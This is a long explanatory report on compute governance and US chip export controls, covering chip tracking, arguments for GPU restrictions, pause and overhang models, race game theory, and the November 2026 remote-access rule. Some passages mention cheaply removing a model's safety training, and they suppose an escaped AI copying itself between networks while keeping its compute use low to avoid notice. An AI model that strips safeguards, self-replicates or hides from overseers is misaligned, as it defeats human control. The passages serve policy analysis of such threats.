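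The chips are less concentrated by building than by owner. A regulator who could reach most of the world's chips through five companies would still have to inspect well over a hundred buildings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that 13 large American sites held about 15% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's current database covers 46%, spread over 99 sites. The largest listed is SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, with almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The biggest projects are becoming easier to spot, because the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

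### Why new chips are easier to track than old ones

Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. New chips come out of a few known factories, where an inspector could record each one before it left. Sold chips may have passed through several owners, and smuggled ones may have no formal records. Some sold chips are probably in military data centres that governments will not open to foreign inspectors. Each country would also have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden stock, which is hard to prove even when it is true.

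Older chips matter less as the total stock grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Chips from before 2025 therefore made up a third of the stock by the end of that year, and would make up a ninth after another year of growth at the same rate. A registry of only new chips could soon cover most of the world's compute.

For safety, however, the absolute number of missing chips matters more than their share. Epoch AI's figures imply a stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a registry that missed one in a thousand would miss 20,000. Someone who connected those in a single cluster and ran them at 40% utilisation could match the training compute of GPT-4 in about a month. Epoch AI also cites an uncertain estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips to China in 2024, which would be plenty for a large training run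 despite being a tiny share of the world's stock.

### The comparison with uranium

Advocates of compute governance often compare chips with uranium, which governments have tracked for decades. Processing plants turn uranium ore into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or, with more enrichment, weapons material. Sastry and colleagues liken this to making chips and then using them to train a model, which may or may not reach a dangerous level of capability. They acknowledge that the match is inexact. A chip is more like the centrifuge used to enrich uranium, because it processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium.

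Enriching uranium and training a large AI model are both slow, expensive and measurable. Nuclear inspectors calculate a country's "breakout time", the minimum time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. A chip inspector could likewise calculate how long a country's chips would need for a training run of a given size. Many nuclear controls would also carry over to chips, including serial numbers, inspections and export licences. Chips should be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control club of governments, restricts items that have both civilian and military uses, and each of these has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

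Chips are harder to control than uranium in some respects. Port detectors can pick up uranium's radiation, but chips emit nothing distinctive. Enriched uranium has few uses, while the same AI chip can train a dangerous model or run a film recommendation system. Physics also roughly fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI capability.

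The most serious difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI models can be copied. A group that obtains a bomb design still has to find the uranium, which has stopped most of them. Someone who downloads a model's weights needs only a few chips to run it, because the training has already been done. Chip controls can therefore delay the first dangerous model, but they are much weaker once someone has released one.

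The record of nuclear controls is encouraging but mixed. There has been no nuclear terrorism since 1945, and few countries have built nuclear weapons, though North Korea built them partly through illegal supply networks. The controls also took decades to develop, often following international crises, and AI regulators may not have that long.

### What would weaken these advantages

Compute would become harder to detect if developers could train large models across many small sites, or if better chips let them do the same work with less power. Epoch AI already worries that it is missing many data centres below 100 megawatts. But it expects designs without visible cooling to become less practical as chips draw more power.

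Wider ownership of chips would make it harder to deny anyone access to them. For now ownership is becoming more concentrated, but France, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other countries are investing in their own AI infrastructure. Barnett warns that governments expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips beforehand. The prospect of a ban could therefore add to the hidden stockpiles that would later undermine it.

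Chips would be harder to count if more companies designed them for their own use, because outsiders could not work out the numbers from sales revenue. Epoch AI is already least confident about its figures for Amazon's Trainium. New number formats would also make different chips harder to compare.

The supply chain can become less concentrated without escaping control. If Intel and Samsung take business from TSMC, regulators will have more factories to watch, but the companies will still be under US and South Korean jurisdiction. A complete second chain in China would be a much bigger problem, because other governments would have no obvious way to limit its output. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows one sign of progress towards such a chain: the Chinese company CXMT increased its share of the DRAM market from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026. DRAM is the type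 of memory that manufacturers stack to make high-bandwidth memory. But a full chain also needs advanced lithography equipment, and in 2025 Pilz and colleagues judged that a lack of it had severely hampered Chinese chip production. US export controls are meant to prolong that shortage, but they also give China a strong reason to end it.

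## How would restricting GPUs make AI safer?

Advocates give six arguments that restricting chips would make AI safer. These arguments support different policies, and some of them conflict.

### Denying chips to dangerous users

The most familiar argument is that restricting GPUs denies them to people who would use a very capable model to do harm or would build one carelessly. Building such a model takes thousands of advanced chips, so fewer of these people could build a dangerous one without access to them. Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher, made this case in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. He estimated that fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. A regulator could vet that few customers individually, so the argument supports rules about particular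 buyers, such as export licences and stricter know-your-customer checks.

However, instead of building its own model, a malicious group can download an open-weight model or steal a closed one, and then alter it cheaply. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had tested for safety before releasing its weights. The altered model complied with the vast majority of harmful requests, and no plausible chip control would stop someone from getting a single GPU.

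Heim accepts that denying access to GPUs only delays the spread of dangerous models. He expects that when such models become cheap to train, large, lawful organisations will have much better models than everyone else, and he hopes they can use these for defence. Sastry and colleagues would set aside compute for this work. The argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biological threats. A strong model might find and repair a security flaw before a weaker one exploits it, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

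### Controlling training rather than use

According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a few can run it afterwards. The prevention argument adds that nobody can reliably recall or destroy a trained model, and that some models could do enormous harm even if only a few people ran them. It concludes that a government therefore has to stop such a model before anyone finishes training it. Officials have a good chance of finding a cluster of 10,000 chips, but to stop people from using the finished model, they would have to find every group of a few chips running it.

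Models are hard to destroy partly because, during training, developers spread copies of the weights across many chips and regularly save intermediate versions. Barnett adds that someone might extract the weights even from secure hardware through a side channel, a physical signal such as the chip's power use, and that this would be easier for the developer than for an outsider.

Sastry and colleagues explain why a few copies of a model could be enough to cause harm. If a model designs a new pathogen, the design can spread even after its users switch the model off. A model that is good at hacking might copy itself from one network to another. These dangers could arise even if a company used the model only internally, where it might have easier access to private code and its own weights. Barnett would also restrict models that are harmless themselves but could do enough AI research to produce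 a dangerous successor.

The prevention argument supports a limit on large training runs, whoever carries them out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block any run above a set amount of compute. Barnett's proposal would move large clusters into monitored data centres but let people keep using existing models.

Critics object that catastrophic risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions before any harm occurs. Governments usually let companies build things and penalise them if the products cause harm. Nobody can tell before training whether a model will be dangerous, so a limit would also block harmless ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that people must look for evidence of danger in a way that "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger", as quoted by Lawfare. A ban on training makes that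 harder, because researchers can't test a model that hasn't been trained.

Sastry and colleagues reply that prior controls make sense where the harm would be so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards. A company cannot compensate the victims of a global catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Scher and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the inability to predict dangerous capabilities is itself a reason for conservative limits. Barnett likewise expects no clear warning before a point of no return. But this reasoning would justify a ban at almost any level of risk, so it needs some account of what would be lost through delay.

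*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, estimates how much a delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. It supposes that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would end both ordinary death and other threats to civilisation. On that assumption, each year of delay lets about 0.75% of the world's population die and adds perhaps a 0.1% chance of some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. Carlsmith concludes that delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations.

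If the risk starts at 20% and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by 2 percentage points, and the delay is clearly worthwhile. If the risk starts at 1%, the same work lowers it by only 0.1 points, which barely meets the lowest standard. Carlsmith thinks several years of delay would probably pass the test in a well-coordinated world, but he criticises advocates who would accept restrictions for a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk was falling. He also reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted only the interests of people alive today, found that a delay of more than a few years was rarely worthwhile, even if the initial risk was 99%.

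Governments can also prepare to restrict training without doing so yet. Barnett recommends that they track chips and develop ways to monitor them now, at a fairly small cost, so that a later government could act if the evidence became stronger. Uncertainty about the risk is a much better objection to an immediate ban than to these preparations.

### Limiting how many copies can run

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei compared future AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz describes this as millions of systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. The scale-of-use argument is that limiting chips for inference also limits how much a dangerous system can do at once, because each copy of a model takes up computing power and each chip can do only so much work per second.

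If one copy of a model needs ten chips, for example, an owner of 100,000 chips can run 10,000 copies and a group with 100 chips can run ten. Even if the smaller group had stolen the model, it could do only a thousandth as much with it. This partly answers the objection that chip controls are useless once a model has leaked.

Heim uses similar reasoning about a model that escapes and spreads between computers. He says data centres typically keep at least 80% of their capacity busy, so an intruder would soon have to displace paying customers' work, and somebody would notice. Some criminals who secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers use only 20% of a machine's processing power to avoid detection. An AI system could do this too, but it would run more slowly or in fewer copies.

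Limiting the number of copies of a model would not prevent harms that need only one, such as the design of a pathogen. Most inference also serves ordinary customers, so a general limit would mainly affect them. The argument works better for harms that grow with the number of copies, such as simultaneous attacks on thousands of networks or the automation of AI research. It therefore supports rules for only the largest inference operations. Sastry and colleagues suggest a mild version of such rules, in which governments would find out who has the most inference capacity.

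### Giving safety rules force

A developer may break a safety rule it expects to be expensive if the penalty is small or slow. Frontier developers cannot work without chips, and most rent theirs from companies that can cut them off. According to the enforcement argument, a government can therefore make developers follow its rules by threatening to take away their chips. This argument supports registries, licences for large training runs and duties on cloud providers, and it requires only those who break the rules to lose access.

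An article in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, describes how this might work. A registry would record who owned each advanced chip. Anyone planning a large training run would register it beforehand, with details of the safety measures and tests. If the developer broke the rules, the regulator could fine it, confiscate chips or stop the run. The regulator would have to act within weeks or months, since a frontier run can be over in 100 days. By comparison, the American antitrust case against the Bell telephone company took about a decade. The article cites as a precedent the US government's closure of Silk Road, an illegal online market, by finding the data centres that hosted it.

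Stopping a training run can prevent a dangerous model from being built, while a fine may come after the model already exists. Cloud companies make money from the customers they would have to cut off, so Sastry and colleagues would have regulators decide when to stop a run and cloud companies carry out the decision. A company that owns its chips, such as Google, would have to obey the order itself or face physical seizure of the chips.

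The main objection is that restrictions may move AI development to less careful places. When the podcast's host asked what would stop a company from training its model abroad, Heim answered that the United States and its allies could send chips only to countries that enforced the same rules. That works while the United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips, but it doesn't affect chips already delivered elsewhere, and it would fail if China built its own complete supply chain.

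Displacement can also happen without anyone moving abroad. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky warns that rules with enough loopholes work like an honour system. The people most worried about AI might leave the field while the least worried race ahead, so capabilities might grow even faster relative to protective measures. Suppose a careless developer is six months behind a careful one. If a rule delays the careful developer by 12 months and the careless one ignores it, the careless one ends up six months ahead. If the rule delays both equally, the careful developer stays ahead.

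Chip rules depend less on honesty than most rules do, because inspectors can count chips. Persuading enough countries to join is harder. In the discussion of the essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic noted that governments had mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a totalitarian world government. The essay's author still expected governments to either attempt a pause with too few countries or give up on it. The risk that AI development will move to countries without restrictions is a good reason not to adopt a leaky restriction alone, but it is a weak objection to one that covers nearly every country with large GPU clusters.

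### Buying time for safety research

Safety research and lawmaking take time. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, AI models went from hardly being able to program to writing most of the leading AI companies' software. If capabilities grow partly because developers use more compute, slowing the growth of compute gives researchers and governments longer to prepare for each new level of capability. Carlsmith considers this the basic case for restraint. He wants researchers to use the time on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and he expects AI systems to do much of this research.

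The argument for gaining time supports limits on everybody. Sastry and colleagues discuss an annual quota on the production of AI chips, which would raise prices and discourage investment in new factories. They also describe a government reserve that would buy most or all new advanced chips and control their release. If AI seemed to be advancing too fast, the reserve might deliver half of each order and hold back the other half for at least six months. The stored chips would lose value as better ones appeared. Scher and colleagues favour a much longer halt to AI development. They think even five years might not be enough, and that a limit on compute would fail unless governments also restricted research into better algorithms.

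The most common objection is that a pause would create an "overhang", a store of unused computing power that developers could use once the pause ended. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, gives the example of a five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities, during which chips keep improving. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train much larger models than before.

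The jump could be large. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, it would grow 27-fold in three years. If the largest training run grew by the same factor after a three-year pause, the resulting model would score about 21 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the estimated 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. That is more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The worry is that developers would skip the intermediate models, so researchers could not learn from them. The pause would not put developers ahead of where they would otherwise have been, because they would have had these chips without it too.

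*Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that this objection holds only if most progress on alignment comes from studying nearly superhuman models, and if the rebound is so fast that researchers know less about safety at each level of capability than they would have without the pause. The post argues that a pause directly causes delay, and that nobody should assume an indirect effect outweighs this without looking at the details. A commenter responds that three new generations of GPUs, each four times as good as the last, could let developers buy 64 times as much compute after three years. This overestimates how fast chips improve, since NVIDIA's Rubin is only four times as fast as the much older H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, but a growing number of chips could have a similar effect.

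Historical evidence gives little support to either side. Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no clear example. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts also doubts that a good historical comparison exists. It expects progress after a pause to fall somewhere between catching up with the old trend and resuming at the old speed from where it stopped.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the most exact treatment, in an economic model of a single AI laboratory. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months, and it uses half for capability research and 5% for safety. Capabilities advance at this rate:

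**speed of progress = research productivity of the current model × √(compute used for capability research)**

Each month of operating a powerful model carries some risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, and so does each step to a stronger model. Gan's figure for the overall risk at full speed, 75%, is a judgement taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

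In this scenario, pausing capability research for the first year and moving all its compute to safety reduces the risk from 75% to 15%, provided that the laboratory then resumes capability research at its original pace. The laboratory's total compute has quadrupled by then, so it can maintain that pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The spare compute could go to customers or more safety research.

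In the model, a one-year pause lowers the risk from 75% to about 70% even if safety research achieves nothing and the laboratory then resumes at full effort. The overhang gives the laboratory four times the compute, so it passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster and spends less time operating each AI model. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the risk, because the laboratory spends the pause operating a more dangerous AI model.

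This result depends on the assumption that a step to a stronger model is equally dangerous however quickly the laboratory takes it. People who worry about overhang believe fast steps are more dangerous because nobody has time to study the results. Gan acknowledges that if they are right, a rapid catch-up could increase the risk. The overhang debate centers on whether speed makes each step more dangerous, which nobody has measured.

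The laboratory in Gan's model stops its research while its stock of chips keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, notes that a laboratory which pauses this way reaches every later level with more compute. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a proposed worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, which rival states could verify fairly easily and which would leave far fewer chips for a sudden jump. But safety researchers would not get new chips either, and in Gan's model a pause without growing compute only adds to the danger if safety research achieves nothing.

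AI Impacts points out that overhang does not matter if a limit is permanent and nobody can evade it. Ending the restriction gradually is a less demanding solution. Carlsmith would have developers meet new safety standards before each stage, and rejects a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. A chip reserve could work the same way if it released its stock slowly, but a government that closed it suddenly would cause the jump that critics fear.

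### Preserving a lead

Some developers and governments may be more cautious than others. If a cautious one is ahead, it can slow down to do safety work without losing first place. Restricting its rivals' access to chips lengthens its lead, which gives it more time for that work. This argument supports export controls against particular countries.

Amodei wants democracies to develop AI quickly enough to stay ahead of autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports his view that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that there is "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" at such a critical time. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from restricting their access to chips.

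Gan's scenario shows how much a lead could help. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead, but estimates that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The leader therefore has 30 months, with 18 for development at full speed and 12 for delay. If its regulator wanted to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 5% a month, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take about 17 months if the laboratory used all its compute for it, or 34 months if safety research were also half as productive as Gan assumes. In the second case, the leader would run out of time. Chip restrictions that added six months to the lead would give it 36 months, making success possible, though not certain, because the laboratory also needs compute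 to develop its models.

All of this depends on the leader using its lead for safety. A company under commercial pressure may prefer to release a better product. Carlsmith warns that if every developer races to gain a lead to use later, the lead may be too small to help. He proposes domestic regulation, which he considers much more achievable than an international agreement. Without it, nothing would oblige the leader to use the time that chip restrictions abroad give it to be careful.

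### Would denial make a race worse?

A country that cannot buy chips may conclude that its rival intends to dominate it. It would then have reason to spend more on AI, build its own chips and hide its progress. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure to expand the American missile programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether blocking access to compute speeds up algorithmic progress. Sastry and colleagues think the incentives to find better algorithms are already very strong, so restrictions may add little to them.

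Carlsmith's example of two countries racing to superintelligence helps test the objection. Each country believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. To complete the example, suppose each country values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, a shared outcome at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows the expected value for one country.

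| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| **Government rushes** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The government does better by rushing if its rival rushes (0.35 against 0.20) and by holding back if its rival holds back (0.68 against 0.50). Carlsmith compares this to a "stag hunt", a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as it expects the other to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. The government's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do, and if it treats the rival's bad faith as certain, it may provoke the race it fears.

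Now suppose that chip restrictions give the government a 90% chance of winning a race. The value of a race rises to 0.47 for the government and falls to 0.23 for its rival. If the government rushes, the rival now gains almost nothing by rushing too, since it would get 0.20 by holding back. An agreement would still be worth 0.68 to each side, so the rival has more to gain from one than before, but the government has less.

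On these numbers, denying chips to the weaker country makes a race less attractive to it and more attractive to the stronger country. The table does not account for the possibility that the weaker country responds by building its own chips, which could restore its chances after some years. The race objection is therefore strongest when restrictions last long enough for a rival to replace the missing chips and the rival is offered no agreement in the meantime.

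### Where the arguments conflict

The lead argument depends on the cautious side continuing to build, while the time argument is that everyone should slow down. Amodei has made both arguments. According to Gan, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, that slower growth in capabilities could give safety work an extra year or two. The two positions are compatible as long as the leader slows down by less than its lead. A longer delay requires the rival's cooperation, and a country that has lost access to chips would be agreeing to stay behind if it joined a common freeze.

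One possible solution is to use the lead as a bargaining tool. Carlsmith describes an earlier proposal by Amodei for a coalition of democracies that would use rewards and pressure to bring other countries into a global system. Access to chips could be one of the rewards, but it would be worth less as China produced more of its own. Scher and colleagues instead propose an agreement that the United States and China would join voluntarily, and under which they would halt together. Neither side could train ahead of the other, and a government that wanted the agreement would have to stop treating the other side's chip shortage as an advantage.

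Denying chips to a company also makes it harder to enforce safety rules on it, because a government cannot threaten to withdraw chips from a company that has none. Heim prefers cloud computing to chip exports partly because cloud access remains easy to withdraw. On that reasoning, a government might let a foreign developer rent chips in a data centre where the government can cut off access, on condition that the developer follows safety rules. The November 2026 restrictions on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres make it harder for those companies to train models, but they also leave the United States with less access to withdraw if one of them does something dangerous.

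## How do US chip export controls work, and what have they achieved?

The November 2026 restrictions are the latest of many changes to the export controls the United States introduced in October 2022. BIS can require a licence from anyone who ships an advanced chip made with American technology, even between two foreign countries, though it has no authority over a laboratory in Beijing. After four years of controls, Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, yet their best models are only a few months behind.

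### Which chips need a licence

The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on arithmetic speed and one on the speed of links to other chips. NVIDIA kept its Chinese customers by selling them the A800 and H800, which had slower links but could still do AI arithmetic very fast. In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links and relied on arithmetic alone, so these chips needed a licence too. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers. For an H100 doing dense 16-bit arithmetic:

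**989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800**

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a chip that runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers has the same TPP for both. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more generally needed a licence for export to China, and lower limits applied to small chips with high performance for their size.

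NVIDIA responded again by designing the H20 to fall just below the new limits (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). The H20 has a TPP of about 2,400, or 15% of the H100's, but its memory is faster. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for inference, so Chinese companies that wanted H20s for inference lost much less than the TPP figure suggests.

Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply controlled chips to any company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China, regardless of where the chips are going. For example, NVIDIA would need a licence to sell H100s to a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore. But the rules did not clearly stop a Singaporean company from buying the same chips and renting them to Tencent, and BIS didn't write a rule specifically for that case until November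 2026.

### A year of reversals

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS didn't formally repeal it for another 18 months. Meanwhile, exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had absorbed some of them. BIS had to issue *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* on 31 May 2026 to confirm that sellers still needed licences to supply Chinese companies abroad.

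Policy on sales to China itself changed even faster. According to Khawam, the administration banned H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security, but Khawam thinks it more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and hold out for something better. In December the administration said it would allow sales of the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory. Beijing told its large technology companies to pause their orders for that chip too.

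BIS put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now reviews licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay American customers' orders and that the buyer will check who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers.

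Khawam reports that the last limit would allow China nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If one developer connected them all and ran them at 40% utilisation for 100 days, it could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, doubted that anyone could verify the certifications, since a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China.

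NVIDIA has sold fewer H200s to China than US policy allowed. By December 2026, it had stopped selling licensed H200s there, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, although it still earned $2.4 billion in a quarter from less advanced chips in China. The US and Chinese governments had both delayed H200 shipments, so the whole shortfall cannot be attributed to US controls.

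### The rule on rented chips

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, covers chips rented over the internet. Export controls apply to things that move, and renting a chip remotely moves nothing, so BIS placed the new condition on shipping the chip. Anyone who ships advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS also requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

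If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later takes on a Chinese customer, the rule treats the change of use as a new transfer. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule still applies if the chips are put into a foreign-made server. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

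The limit is equivalent to a fairly small cluster:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s**

A Malaysian data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without crossing the limit, but not 800. Splitting the 800 between two sites would not help if the sites shared work and data as a single system. It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. A Rubin GPU is almost nine times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of around 140,000, so about 85 of them reach the limit, little more than one of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks.

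A company that rented 760 H100s and ran them at 40% utilisation would need just over two years to match the compute used to train GPT-4, which is now an old model. The limit should therefore prevent frontier training in any one rented data centre, but it does not obviously prevent a company from renting 700 H100s in each of twenty unconnected data centres. Those 14,000 chips would be awkward to use for a single large training run but useful for inference and small experiments.

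BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. This protects a large, harmless business. But the same chips can train a language model, so how well the exemption works depends on how well regulators can see what customers are running.

The rule also restricts shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to be transit points for chips bound elsewhere. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips there, whoever will use them, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the seller files reports. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it has threatened import restrictions against any that tolerate evasion. Chip factories already had to presume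 that certain advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless somebody showed otherwise, and BIS has now given some foreign chip designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This may make it harder for a company that can't buy NVIDIA's chips to have its own design manufactured in another country.

BIS will decide applications from data centres case by case, so the rule is not a ban, and its effect depends on how many licences BIS grants. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the details. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

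### What Congress may add

Officials made most of these changes and could reverse them just as quickly. Two bills would write parts of the policy into law. The AI OVERWATCH Act would govern chip sales, and the MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict chipmaking machines. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released an annual defence bill that contains both and would require companies to track exported chips. The House had not yet voted on it, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the bill.

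The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. That version required the Commerce Department to refuse every licence for chips more powerful than the H200. To prevent another chip like the H20, it also required refusal for any chip first sold after 1 January 2026 that reached the H200's class. Negotiators then shortened the ban from two years to 18 months. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the December text would stop sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for those 18 months. (Blackwell is the generation between the H200 and Rubin.) The text would also require the Commerce Department to control remote access by licence, which would make the November rule harder to abandon.

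According to Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the department would have to make certifications to Congress for less advanced chips, similar to those in the January rule. Congress would then have 30 days to block a licence. This power comes from the law on arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block sales since the 1970s. None has succeeded, because a president can veto the resolution and Congress then needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto. Khawam thinks the procedure would still make each controversial sale politically harder. The 18-month ban is the stronger provision because it gives the administration no discretion.

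The MATCH Act targets chipmaking equipment, which China could use to make the AI chips it cannot buy. Chinese factories can still buy some advanced equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Faisal reports that the bill would give allied governments 150 days to align their export controls with American ones. Its sponsors have softened an earlier draft that would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The current version would let ASML service them with American permission. McGuire nevertheless expects this version to end exports of several critical tools that China can still buy.

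### How large is the gap in computing power?

American companies have far more AI compute than Chinese ones, by every available measure. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and company documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Electricity isn't the obstacle, because the campus has up to 286 megawatts for its AI computers, enough to run about 220,000 H100s on the power figures used earlier. That 7% is equivalent to only about 100,000 H100s, so Huawei's chips seem to do roughly half as much work per watt as the H100, which NVIDIA released in 2022.

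Huawei also makes too few chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply each company's chip production by the performance of its chips and conclude that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as NVIDIA. That fits the sales figures for the last quarter of 2025, when Huawei's share of the AI computing power shipped was about a twentieth of NVIDIA's. Huawei plans faster chips, larger systems and better software, and Somala and Bye expect it to improve substantially by 2030. But they think it is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict the most important ways it could expand.

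Chinese companies make up part of the shortfall by renting compute abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*, they had remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, a number forecast to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the November rule. If the 2026 figure is right, Chinese companies could use about as much compute abroad as they legally owned at the end of 2025.

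Smuggling adds an unknown amount. The earlier estimate of more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips in 2024 is very uncertain, and so is the scale of the best-known recent case. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between NVIDIA and the company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If each chip cost $40,000 with its share of a server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 of them. That is an upper limit for this one buyer, since no one has established what fraction, if any, reached China. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate in December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China, according to Faisal.

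The table compares these quantities, which come from different methods and dates, so only the large differences mean much. It gives estimates for H200-class chips in H100-equivalents because the two chips have the same peak arithmetic speed.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Source |
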